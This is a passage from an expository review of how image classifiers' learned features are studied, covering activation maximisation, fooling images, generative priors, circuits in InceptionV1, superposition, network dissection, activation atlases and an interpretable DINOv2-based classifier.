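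where $o_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for image $x$, $\lVert x\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values, and $\lambda$ determines how heavily large pixel values count against the image. Without this penalty, the search could keep raising the score by making the pixels more extreme. The search starts from an image of zeros, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the objective, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats. At the end, the team added the average training image, because the network had learned from photographs with that average subtracted.

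If the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, $\mathbf{w}^{\top}x+b$, the solution is $x=\mathbf{w}/2\lambda$, which is a picture of the weights. It therefore has the same problem with suppressor variables as the weights do. For the classifier that tells white cars from grey ones, the image for "white car" would have bright bodywork and a dark pavement, even though pavements are equally bright in both classes. Deep networks are not weighted sums of pixels, but nothing in the objective rules out the same effect.

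Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit because the search can raise a class's probability by lowering the logits of its rivals. They also tried maximising the probability, with less striking images as a result. The gradient shows the difference:

$$\frac{\partial \ln \hat y_c}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial o_c}{\partial x}-\sum_k \hat y_k\,\frac{\partial o_k}{\partial x}$$

The gradient of a class's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose an image has a probability of 0.5 for car and 0.5 for lorry, and adding a wheel would raise both logits by 2. The wheel would change the log-probability of car by 2 − (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2) = 0, so maximising the probability of car does not favour adding a wheel, whereas maximising its logit does.

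In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also got better-looking images from logits, but they mention another possible explanation, that the softmax may make the search harder. They tried a trick meant to make it easier and saw no improvement, so the question remains open.

Whether an image is made to maximise a class's logit or its probability matters when looking for features that separate classes. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, found that logit images for Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable. Maximising the probability instead produced distinctive patterns, but they called this result preliminary and did not publish the images. If the result holds up, logit images are better for showing what a class looks like, and probability images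 are better for showing what distinguishes it from the most similar classes.

### High confidence without an object

The best-known evidence that classifiers respond to isolated traits comes from images made to maximise the probability a classifier gives a class. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm that kept the best image found so far for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In each round, the algorithm picked one of these images at random, altered it slightly and ran it through a version of AlexNet. If the altered image got a higher probability for any class than that class's current best, it replaced that image.

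"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" tested two ways of encoding evolved images. In the direct encoding, each pixel's colour values could mutate separately, so the images looked like static. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in these images was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. In the indirect encoding, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The median for these images reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. For real photographs, the median was 60.3%, or 86.7% among those AlexNet classified correctly.

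Nguyen and colleagues judged that people would not recognise the objects in these images, but did not test this with viewers. Once someone knows the label, they can often see what the classifier responded to. The "baseball" image has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" image has a grid of buttons. The "starfish" image combines the orange of the animal with the blue of water, which isn't part of a starfish. The researchers' explanation was that evolution only had to produce features unique to a class, not everything typical of it.

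Many of the images repeated one element, like an image by Simonyan and colleagues that had a fox's ears all over it. Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand to test whether the repetition mattered, and the network's confidence fell slightly in many images. They argued that a network that had learned the overall structure of objects should give lower scores to images with many pairs of ears, and concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features instead. The experiment shows that extra copies can count as extra evidence, but a network could add up evidence from ears and still have learned something about where ears belong.

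Dogs and cats were much harder to fake, and the images evolved for their classes had low confidence. ImageNet has far more classes for dogs and cats than for cars, for example. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. The network may have learned dogs and cats better because it was trained on so many images of them. Or the evolutionary search may have had trouble finding an image that scored high for one breed and low for all the similar ones, which the softmax requires. The second explanation follows directly from the gradient above, since fur that raises the logits of twenty breeds together does little for the probability of any one of them. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

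Different networks shared some of the exploited traits. When two networks had the same design but were trained from different random starting weights, about 64% of the images evolved on one got the same label from the other. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, the figure was about 20%. So the images reflect both traits that come from the dataset and peculiarities of a single network.

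However, an image without legs can score highly for a class even if the classifier uses legs to recognise it. Suppose stitching alone brings the probability of "baseball" to 99%. Another feature as informative as the wheel in the earlier example, which adds 3.86 to the log-odds, would raise it to 99.98%. Adding that feature to an evolved image would therefore barely improve its score, even though the classifier has learned the feature.

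### The dispute over the jaguar's legs

Many researchers nevertheless explained such images by saying that discriminative training leads a network to learn the jaguar's spots and ignore its legs. Nguyen and colleagues proposed a related hypothesis. A discriminative model divides the space of possible images among its classes, so the region it assigns to "jaguar" can be far larger than the part that contains photographs of jaguars. An image deep inside that region can get a very high probability without resembling any of those photographs. A generative model would also estimate $p(x)$, and could reject the image as improbable.

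All three authors of the fooling paper were also among the authors of the reply. Yosinski and colleagues argued that the earlier images looked unnatural because the search had used too weak an image prior, a constraint that pushes an image towards looking natural. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, later put the two kinds of search into one formula. Each step changes the image $x$ to

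$$x+\epsilon_1\frac{\partial \ln p(x)}{\partial x}+\epsilon_2\frac{\partial \ln p(y=c\mid x)}{\partial x}+\text{noise}$$

The first gradient, scaled by $\epsilon_1$, moves the image towards natural images in general, and the second, scaled by $\epsilon_2$, moves it towards class $c$. When $\epsilon_1=0$, the search has no prior and tends to produce fooling images.

The unnatural look may also have causes unrelated to what the classifier has learned about animals. Images made without a prior are full of fine, high-contrast patterns. Yosinski and colleagues found that first-layer filters for coarse edges had average activations about 17 times as large as those for fine edges. They suggested that the next layer compensates by giving the fine filters larger weights, which amplify fine detail as the gradient passes back to the pixels. Olah and colleagues suspected that the patterns come from stages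 where the network skips or pools positions, because these stages leave a chequerboard pattern in the gradient.

Yosinski and colleagues used four simple priors to constrain the images they generated. One shrank all pixel values slightly at every step, and another blurred the image every few steps. The other two set pixels to zero, one if they were already close to zero and the other if they contributed little to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that complemented one another. In their beetle images, which were 227 pixels wide, the structure extended over more than 100 pixels. They concluded that the network's weights encode a jaguar's spots and, to some extent, its four legs.

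Blurring and shrinking contain no information about beetle anatomy, so the arrangement of parts must have come mainly from the classifier. This is the best argument for the researchers' view. But they chose the settings, and the images they published for most classes, by how easy the images were to interpret. They also maximised the units just before the softmax, whereas the fooling images maximised the probability after it. Legs that a jaguar shares with rival classes do less to raise that probability, so a search that maximises it is less likely to produce them.

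The change of objective can't account for the entire difference, because a better prior brings out more of the object even when the objective is the probability. "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" also includes images made by following the gradient of the probability. Without a prior, these were mostly unrecognisable at 99.99% confidence. Adding shrinking and blurring made the images more recognisable, although with the strongest blurring many classes never reached 99% confidence.

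### Whether the prior supplies the legs

Stronger priors produce more convincing animals, but it becomes harder to tell what the classifier contributed. By Bayes' rule, the images that the combined search favours follow

$$p(x\mid y=c)\propto p(x)\,p(y=c\mid x)$$

Suppose the classifier responds only to a jaguar's coat, and the prior is a perfect model of natural photographs. The search will still produce images of jaguars with legs, because that is how the coat appears in natural photographs. A realistic image made with a perfect prior therefore can't show whether the classifier responds to legs.

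The priors that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016 came closer to this situation. The team used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image. Two members, Dosovitskiy and Brox, had earlier trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The training rewarded images that matched the original photograph in pixels and features, and that a second network could not distinguish from real photographs. The team then searched by changing the list of numbers instead of the pixels, so they could only reach images the generator could produce.

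The images looked almost real. Nguyen and colleagues took this as evidence against the view that classifiers learn only discriminative traits such as colour and texture. They also reported no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit. They had picked the settings that gave the best-looking images, so some of the realism evidently had little to do with the classifier's response.

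To test whether a classifier could override the generator's bias towards natural images, researchers trained three new classifiers, each on 2,000 classes. Half the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs. The other half contained the same photographs, cut into quarters and randomly reassembled for the first classifier, with the colour channels swapped for the second, and blurred for the third. For the altered classes, the same generator produced cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out detail, so the classifiers could override its bias.

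This is good evidence that the prior does not determine everything in the images. But each classifier had to distinguish ordinary photographs from altered ones, so the arrangement of the quarters was itself a feature that distinguished the classes. The test shows that the method reveals an object's layout when the classification task depends on it, but not that an ordinary classifier, which never has to tell a whole jaguar from a cut-up one, has learned that layout.

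A second test has the same limitation but suggests another possible reason for the missing legs. The generator often drew dogs as legless patches of fur. Only 4% of the Irish terrier photographs in the training set were what the researchers called canonical, roughly meaning that the dog was standing on four legs. They moved these photographs into a separate class and trained a new classifier. The image for the new class showed a terrier standing on its feet, and a similar split for "school bus" produced an entire bus with wheels and windows. A class image may therefore lack legs because the photographs seldom show them, rather than because discriminative training leaves them out.

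Evidence from categories absent from the generator's training set is mixed. In the *Plug & Play* experiments, Nguyen and colleagues combined an ImageNet generator with a classifier of places and got realistic alleys and hotel rooms. When they combined it with a captioning network, they failed to get good images of people or giraffes, neither of which was a training category. This failure would be expected if the generator supplies much of an animal's shape. The researchers also gave other explanations, including that captions contain many words whose gradients may conflict and that the captioning network is easy to fool.

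Another way around the problem is to train a classifier that needs almost no prior. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used adversarial training, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training photographs. For each photograph, an algorithm looks for the small change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that does the most damage to the classification. The network then learns from the altered version.

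The researchers altered photographs or random noise to maximise the activation of single units in the last hidden layer, without any penalty or blurring. With an ordinary network, the results usually looked meaningless or hardly differed from the starting image. With an adversarially trained network, recognisable features appeared, and each unit produced the same concept from different starting images. Those concepts also appeared in the test photographs that excited the units most.

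The adversarially trained network also kept more information about each photograph than its task required. Engstrom and colleagues took the activations that a photograph produced in the last hidden layer and searched for another image that produced the same ones. The image they found resembled the photograph, even when the photograph showed a kind of object that was not among the network's classes. With an ordinary network, the same search could find an image that produced almost exactly the same activations but looked nothing like the photograph.

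So a network trained only to classify can represent much more of an object than a few separating traits. But Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior. It requires the network to ignore small changes that people also ignore, which pushes it towards features that people recognise. Their images are therefore weak evidence about the features of ordinary classifiers, which the researchers were trying to improve on. The images also show individual units rather than classes, so they don't show whether the logit for "jaguar" depends on legs.

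Olah and colleagues arrange all these methods on a scale from unconstrained search, which leads to noise, to a search through real photographs, which returns accidental combinations such as cars and roads. Learned generators are close to the photograph end. Olah and colleagues worked nearer the middle. They randomly shifted, rotated and resized the image slightly at each step so that only patterns that survived these changes could build up.

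A single synthesised image could mislead about what a unit responds to. For one unit, the image showed what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Several more images, synthesised to differ from each other, all had fur, but some had no eyes. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to the fur.

### The dumbbell and the arm

In the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and changed it to raise a network's score for one class, with a prior that required neighbouring pixels to be correlated. Like Yosinski and colleagues, they were surprised by how much of the information needed to draw objects was contained in a network trained to classify images. Their images for "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm holding the weight, which was the first well-known shortcut found in this way. They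 suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

A prior about neighbouring pixels can't produce an arm, so the arm must have come from the classifier. This makes the picture stronger evidence than the image of a lawn mower on grass in later work by Nguyen and colleagues. They took the grass as a sign that the unit had learned to respond to it, but their generator had been trained on ImageNet and might have added the grass on its own.

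The dumbbell images do not establish how much the classifier relies on the arm. Mordvintsev and colleagues did not report the network's dumbbell score for a dumbbell on the floor or for an arm with an empty hand. They showed that the network represents arms in connection with dumbbells and that drawing an arm probably raises the score, but not that an arm alone could trigger the class.

### Real photographs and descriptions in words

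More recent methods try to make the images easier to recognise without a generator. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, object to generators for the reason given above, that nobody can tell which parts of the image come from the classifier. Their method records how the activations in each channel are distributed for real photographs of a class, then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution, rather than maximising an activation. An image filled with repeated ears would produce more high activations than the photographs do, so the method discourages such repetition.

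CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, picked the right class for 66.6% of the images that VITAL made from ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. CLIP was right for 69.1% of real photographs, but for only 12.9% of the images from MACO, a leading activation-maximisation method. ResNet-50 itself assigned only 29.4% of MACO's images to the intended class, which shows that an image made to raise one logit can raise others even more. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images also got the best ratings.

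Much of this success may come from the photographs. An image that matches the activations of real zebras will tend to have a zebra's legs even if the logit for "zebra" depends only on stripes, so the objection to generators applies here too. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues reduce the problem by weighting each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit. With this weighting, they found that the three units most relevant to "zebra" responded to stripes and coat texture. The units for "pineapple" responded to groups of fruit, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of overfitting, since many training photographs show pineapples in groups.

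Other methods describe in words what activates a class. DEXTER (2025) uses a language model and an image generator to find a description whose generated images strongly activate the class, but it needs access to the classifier's weights. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a successor by several of the same researchers, removes that requirement and is designed for commercial classifiers that reveal only their output probabilities.

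UNBOX begins with the prompt "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws it, and the classifier returns a probability for the class under investigation. The program compares this with a running average of earlier probabilities and turns the result into a short instruction, such as to make only small changes because confidence has improved. One language model then suggests how to change the prompt, and a second rewrites it in at most 20 words. The program also records successful prompts and tests each of their words by having the generator draw it alone. The search ends after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the classifier chooses the right class ten times in a row. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so a full search takes around four hours.

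For ResNet-50, the similarity between the resulting words and the true class name averaged 0.64. DEXTER scored 0.47, random words scored 0.03, and a method with access to both the weights and a set of photographs scored 0.77. For a vision transformer, UNBOX had the highest score of the methods compared, 0.49. These scores are hard to interpret because if a classifier recognises snorkels by the water, an accurate description of what excites it will differ from the word "snorkel". Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect a biased classifier rather than a failure of the method.

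In ResNet-50, images of water, waves and marine animals often triggered the "snorkel" class without a snorkel in them. In the vision transformer, scenes of someone typing triggered "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. These results are more informative than the dumbbell images because words were tested one at a time, and a generator has little reason to draw a snorkel when the prompt is just "water". But a prompt counted as successful if the classifier gave the class a probability of only 1%. That is ten times what an even split among 1,000 classes would give, but far from enough for the classifier to choose the class.

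On Waterbirds, the set of composite images whose backgrounds mostly match the birds, a variant of the method started from "a picture of a bird" and found "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The team used such words to sort the training pictures into groups, then retrained a classifier to do well on the worst group. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training. This improvement is evidence that the words describe a real shortcut.

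UNBOX searches through language, so it can only find what words can describe. This limits what it can show about whether classifiers use concepts that people would recognise. Carnemolla and colleagues report that it failed on "howler monkey", a class whose photographs often contain dense foliage. They think the classifier relies on fine combinations of texture and shape in the leaves that the language models could not adequately describe, so changing the prompt hardly affected the probability.

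## Parts inside the network: wheels, windows and comparisons between classes

A synthesised image gives an idea of what excites a unit, but not how the network calculates that unit's activation. For that, researchers have to look at the weights connecting units in one layer to those in the next. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Zoom In* for InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which won the ImageNet competition in 2014. They call a set of features and the weights between them a circuit. One of their circuits uses wheels and windows to detect cars.

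### The wiring of a car unit

The car unit is in a layer called mixed4c, roughly in the middle of the network. Its main inputs come from three units in the previous layer, which respond to car windows, car bodies and wheels. Each connection is a small grid of weights, so the effect of a wheel can depend on its position. Windows excite the car unit when they are in the upper part of its field of view and inhibit it when they are in the lower part. Wheels do the opposite. Car bodies excite it almost anywhere, but most strongly in the lower part.

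With made-up weights of +1 and −1, windows above wheels would add 2 to the car unit's input. If the car were upside down, the same parts would subtract 2, and the unit would not respond because the network sets negative values to zero. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah calls the circuit a "very simple, crude recipe" for a car, but the circuit depends on how the parts are arranged. That doesn't fit well with Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects.

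The circuit for dogs' heads fits it even less. ImageNet has about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for parts of dogs. Over three layers, one set of units responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set to heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. A later unit combines the two sets and responds to a head facing either way. Another unit responds to a head with a neck, but only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because a unit that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout could have been enough.

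These circuits show that the network represents some arrangements of parts, but not how much its final answers depend on them. The evidence also comes mostly from reading the largest weights. Many smaller connections remain unexplained, and the published grids merge two successive steps of the calculation, leaving out the operation between them that sets negative values to zero. Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits can be tested, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They had done something similar for units that detect curves, setting all the weights by hand and getting units that behaved much like the originals. They planned to edit the weights of the dog-head circuit in later work.

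The names "window" and "wheel" also need support, because they come partly from synthesised images. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) compares these images to variable names in a computer program. A good name helps the reader and gives some evidence of what the variable holds, but only the program's instructions determine what it holds, and in a network the weights are the instructions. To be sure that the window unit detects windows, a researcher would have to examine its inputs in the same way, if necessary back to the pixels.

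### One unit, several traits

In the layer after the one containing the car unit, the network has no unit just for cars. It spreads the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They think it lets the network represent more features than it has units, and that it works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph.

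Suppose a dog excites three out of a hundred units at a strength of 1, and a car excites all hundred at a strength of 0.1. The activations add up to 3 for the dog and 10 for the car. A later unit that adds them up and responds only above 5 would detect cars, although none of the hundred units responds strongly to one. A layer with $n$ units has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$, so the layer can represent more features than it has units. Olah reports that in small test networks, five features could share two dimensions if each was rare enough.

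Other units, called polysemantic, respond strongly to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Images synthesised to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle trait that cats and cars share.

Polysemantic units and superposition make it risky to treat each unit as one trait. A picture of a dog's head may accurately show what activates a unit most but not show that the unit also helps to represent cars. Removing the unit could then affect the classification of cars for reasons the picture doesn't show. Conversely, a layer without a wheel unit may still have information about wheels. Connections also become harder to interpret, because if two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

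Even units that seem to have one meaning may have more. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Olah says when a curve unit is at about 5% of its maximum activation, the picture usually does not contain the expected curve. This might be noise, or the unit might be doing something else at low activation. Researchers who look only at the photographs that activate a unit most strongly would miss these cases.

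Sparse autoencoders are a way to look for features that do not line up with units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $\mathbf{h}$ from a long list of directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, using only a few of them for any one picture:

$$\mathbf{h}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for most features in most pictures. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many features at once. There can be many more features than units, so "car" and "dog" can have separate features even if the same units respond to both.

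*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the curve units, which researchers had studied more thoroughly than any others. Olah and colleagues had described these units as a family that together covers every orientation. When the later team showed the network artificial curves at many angles and sizes, they found orientations to which no unit responded. The sparse autoencoder recovered features that matched the known curve units. It also recovered features that the study of single units had missed, and these filled several of the gaps.

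In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) found that features from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP responded to more consistent sets of images than CLIP's own units did. Other researchers have begun to replace the units of vision transformers with such features to trace circuits between the features. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) instead automated the search for circuits among the original units of ResNet-50. Their method scores how sensitive one unit is to another, and it found 20 circuits for one photograph.

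A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce the classifier's activations, not its class scores, so finding a clean wheel feature with one would not show that the classifier uses that feature.

### How many units match a name

The car unit is one hand-picked example out of about 10,000 units in InceptionV1. To find out how common such units are, researchers have compared many units with named concepts.

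In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network trained to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and streets. Its training data didn't label the objects in the photographs or their locations, but many of its later units responded to particular objects, such as beds or lamps. The number of units that responded to an object correlated more closely with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart than with how often it appeared. This is unusually direct support for the argument that classifiers learn features that separate categories, although it is a correlation in a single network.

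People had to look at the images and name the units in that study. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this step in *Network Dissection*. They used a collection of images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and textures. For each unit, the method marks the places where its activation is exceptionally high, then compares the marked area with the outlines of each concept. The measure of agreement is intersection over union:

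$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area both marked and inside the outline}}{\text{area marked, inside the outline, or both}}$$

A perfect match scores 1. The method counts a unit as a detector for a concept if the score is at least 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a unit's marked area were as large as the total area of the cars, an overlap of about 8% would be enough.

MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, has published results for the third convolutional layer of one network, listing 110 detectors for 40 concepts among 384 units. Four of the units match "dog". The car unit scores only 0.05, and one of the skyscraper units scores 0.10. For the same layer of another network, CSAIL lists 101 detectors for 38 concepts, including a wheel unit and a car unit that both score 0.04. In both layers, more than two thirds of the units match no concept, even with scores this low counted as matches. Some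 of these units may detect something people could name that was not on the list, and deeper layers usually contain more object detectors. But a score of 0.04 is weak evidence that "wheel" is a good description of what a unit does.

In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested whether such units affect the classifier's answers. They set the activations of selected units to zero in a network that classifies scenes. The most important units for "ski resort" included detectors for snow and mountains. Removing a few of the most important units greatly reduced the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but had little effect on its overall accuracy.

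Unlike matching units with outlines, this experiment shows that the decision depends on the units. It doesn't quite show that the decision depends on snow, because with superposition a unit that responds mainly to snow may also carry other information about ski resorts, and setting the unit to zero removes that information too.

### Windows ahead of wheels

Researchers can test a concept even if it doesn't correspond to a unit. In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built a tool that finds groups of similar image patches and estimates how each group affects a class. They applied it to the GoogLeNet layer that contains the car unit.

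The program takes 50 photographs of a class and cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which gives 7,250 patches. It runs the patches through the network and sorts them into ten groups according to their activations. One group might consist mostly of windows. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the activations of this group from those of random patches, and the direction that separates them stands for the concept. Finally, the program checks, for each photograph of the class, whether a small step in that direction would raise the class's score:

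$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{photographs in which the step raises the class score}}{\text{all photographs of the class}}$$

A meaningless direction has an expected score of 0.5. The program repeats the test with 20 different sets of random patches and discards groups whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the tool through an imaginary user who compares seven kinds of vehicle, including jeeps, ambulances and school buses. Windows rank highest among the concepts the classes share, followed by the sides of cars. Wheels and urban backgrounds are also influential, although urban backgrounds are not for jeeps, which are often photographed in deserts or woods. The user is surprised that the most salient concepts are windows and car sides rather than wheels and headlights.

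This is a demonstration of software, not an experiment on cars, and the ranking is hard to interpret. It is based on how often a concept helps, not how much. If windows raised the score for "jeep" by a tiny amount in every photograph and wheels raised it by a large amount in nine out of ten, windows would rank higher. A patch showing the side of a car may also include a wheel. Huang and colleagues did not test the effect of covering or removing windows. In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car, by contrast, covering the wheel had the largest effect, though in a different network.

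The tool's other results are easier to explain. For "zebra", the three most influential concepts are all stripes, and grassland has less influence. GoogLeNet mistook one photograph with very small zebras for llamas. For "tiger cat", a kind of striped domestic cat, tiger stripes have a negative influence. The class contains mislabelled photographs of real tigers, so the concept partly reflects a mistake in the dataset. Participants in the tool's user study, none of them deep learning experts, noticed the mislabelling without prompting. They also found groups of patches with no common theme they could see.

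### Wheels without labels

If networks represent wheels because training rewards them for telling cars from other things, then networks trained without labels should be less likely to represent wheels. Comparing classifiers with these networks therefore tests the argument better than finding more wheel units in classifiers.

*Network Dissection*, an early comparison by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, included several self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images by solving an artificial task, such as predicting colours from a black-and-white picture. These networks had many units for textures but few for objects compared with networks trained on labels.

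Image generators don't fit this pattern. In their 2020 study, Bau, Zhu and colleagues also examined a generator that learned to produce pictures of churches and similar scenes without labels for the objects in them. It had units that matched trees, doors and other objects. Setting the tree units to zero removed trees from the generated pictures and left the buildings largely intact. A generator has to produce trees because the training pictures contain them, whether or not they help to distinguish anything.

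More recent self-supervised networks have narrowed the gap as well. DINOv2 learns without labels, essentially by giving matching outputs for different views of the same picture. In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) kept DINOv2's weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its overall summary of each picture. It recognised 91.7% of the cars in Stanford Cars, a set of photographs sorted by make and model, compared with 92.5% for a ResNet-50 trained with labels from start to finish. On a collection of bird species, DINOv2 scored 87.9% and the ResNet-50 83.9%.

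A linear classifier can only combine features the network already has, so DINOv2 must have learned features that separate car models without being given their names. The comparison does not isolate the effect of labels, since the two networks also differ in design and training data. Training without labels does not always produce such features. When Zimmermann and colleagues built their own classifier on the original DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, it recognised only 37.1% of the birds, compared with 88.3% for the version built on DINOv2.

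A wheel unit in a classifier is weak evidence that the network learned wheels in order to separate classes, because wheels are also useful for generating pictures of cars and probably for matching two views of one car. Matching views also partly involves telling things apart, since a network that gave the same output for every picture would have learned nothing. Labels seem to affect how much of the network is devoted to each feature. InceptionV1's elaborate system for dogs' heads fits its task of distinguishing about a hundred breeds, and Zhou and colleagues found more units for the objects that best separate scenes. A stronger test would be to train the same network on the same photographs with different lists of classes and compare the features.

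Olah and colleagues looked at whether the same features recur in different networks, which they call universality. They found curve units and a few other simple detectors in several designs, including networks trained on places instead of ImageNet, but described this evidence as anecdotal. It covered features from early layers, not wheels. They also warned that two units can respond to almost the same photographs without detecting the same thing. A unit for fur and a unit for dogs' bodies would be an example.

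### Fireboat or streetcar

Comparing two classes is the clearest way to find the features that separate them, because the traits they share cancel out. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) made such comparisons for InceptionV1 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*.

The team ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the activations of all the units in a layer at one random position in each photograph. An algorithm arranged these million lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar lists close together. They divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and synthesised an image to match each average. Each image therefore represents a common combination of units rather than a single unit.

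To estimate how much a combination supports a class, they multiplied the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at that position by the gradient of the class's logit:

$$a_c=\mathbf{h}\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\,o_c$$

This is exact for the last layer before the logits and approximate for earlier ones. Subtracting the values for two classes gives $\mathbf{h}\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}(o_1-o_2)$. Anything the network adds to both logits cancels, so the comparison avoids the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret identified with explanations of a single logit.

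In a layer in the second half of the network, the combinations that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so they are evidence for a fireboat over most other classes but not over a streetcar. Water favours the fireboat, and buildings favour the streetcar. Carter and colleagues cherry-picked these features to keep the comparison short, but the pattern is what the theory would predict, including the use of both background and object as evidence.

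The map also contains large regions for things that few ImageNet classes are about. One region of mixed4c shows people and supports classes such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". Regions that show only water support "starfish" and "sea lion". Like the arm in the dumbbell images, these features show what usually surrounds an object.

In the comparison between "snorkel" and "scuba diver", clear tubes were evidence for "snorkel", and something round, shiny and metallic was evidence for "scuba diver". The metallic feature was also strong evidence for "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues concluded that the network was using a locomotive feature to recognise divers' air tanks. In the comparison between "grey whale" and "great white shark", a feature that supported the shark looked like a baseball. It apparently responded both to red stitching on white leather and to white teeth in a pink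 mouth.

They call these multi-use features. Unlike the unit that responds to cats and cars, these features respond to things that look alike. Anyone can understand the description "round and shiny metal", but it isn't the concept of an air tank. A researcher who named the feature after its strongest class would have called it a locomotive detector.

Carter and colleagues tested a prediction based on this interpretation. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer was "baseball". They then tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 40% of cases. When the researchers chose the most effective size and the best of the four corners for each photograph, the rate rose to about 50%.

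A patch could also work by covering up part of the whale, so the team compared each one with a patch of random noise. More important, the new answer was the particular wrong answer that the map had predicted. This makes the test some of the best evidence that features found by visualisation affect a classifier's decisions. It also shows that these features are seldom decisive alone, since more than half the photographs kept their label or changed to one other than the predicted label when the patch had a fixed position and size.

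Carter and colleagues point out limits to the test. They tried it on one network, and not every pair of classes produced a usable patch. Noodles, which were only slightly on the "wok" side of the map, were less effective at changing the answer for a frying pan. The team suspected that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks. Patches optimised by computer to fool a network work far more reliably than a baseball or noodles, so some features that strongly influence the classifier may not look like anything a person would think to paste in.

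### Two blackbirds and a beak

Fireboats and streetcars differ in many ways, but two species of blackbird may share almost every visible trait, so a comparison between them should come down to a few details. Zimmermann and colleagues designed their classifier so that anyone can read these details directly from it.

DINO-QPM takes the output of DINOv2 for each small patch of a picture and passes it through a small network trained on labels. An optimisation procedure then selects 50 features and assigns exactly five to each class. It favours features that go with the class, differ from one another and respond to a small area. The score of a class is simply the sum of its five features. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird have four features in common, which cancel in the comparison:

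$$o_{\text{Brewer's}}-o_{\text{rusty}}=f_{24}-f_{r}$$

Here $f_{24}$ is the feature that the network uses only for Brewer's blackbird, and $f_r$ is the one it uses only for the rusty blackbird. $f_{24}$ is strongest at the beak, which bird guides also recommend using to identify these species.

DINO-QPM recognised 88.3% of the birds and 94.0% of the cars, more than the linear classifier that could use all 768 numbers in DINOv2's summary. A version with only four features per class did equally well. A few features per class are therefore enough to separate many similar classes, but these results can't establish whether ordinary classifiers rely on so few, because Zimmermann and colleagues imposed the limit and the training adapts the features to it.

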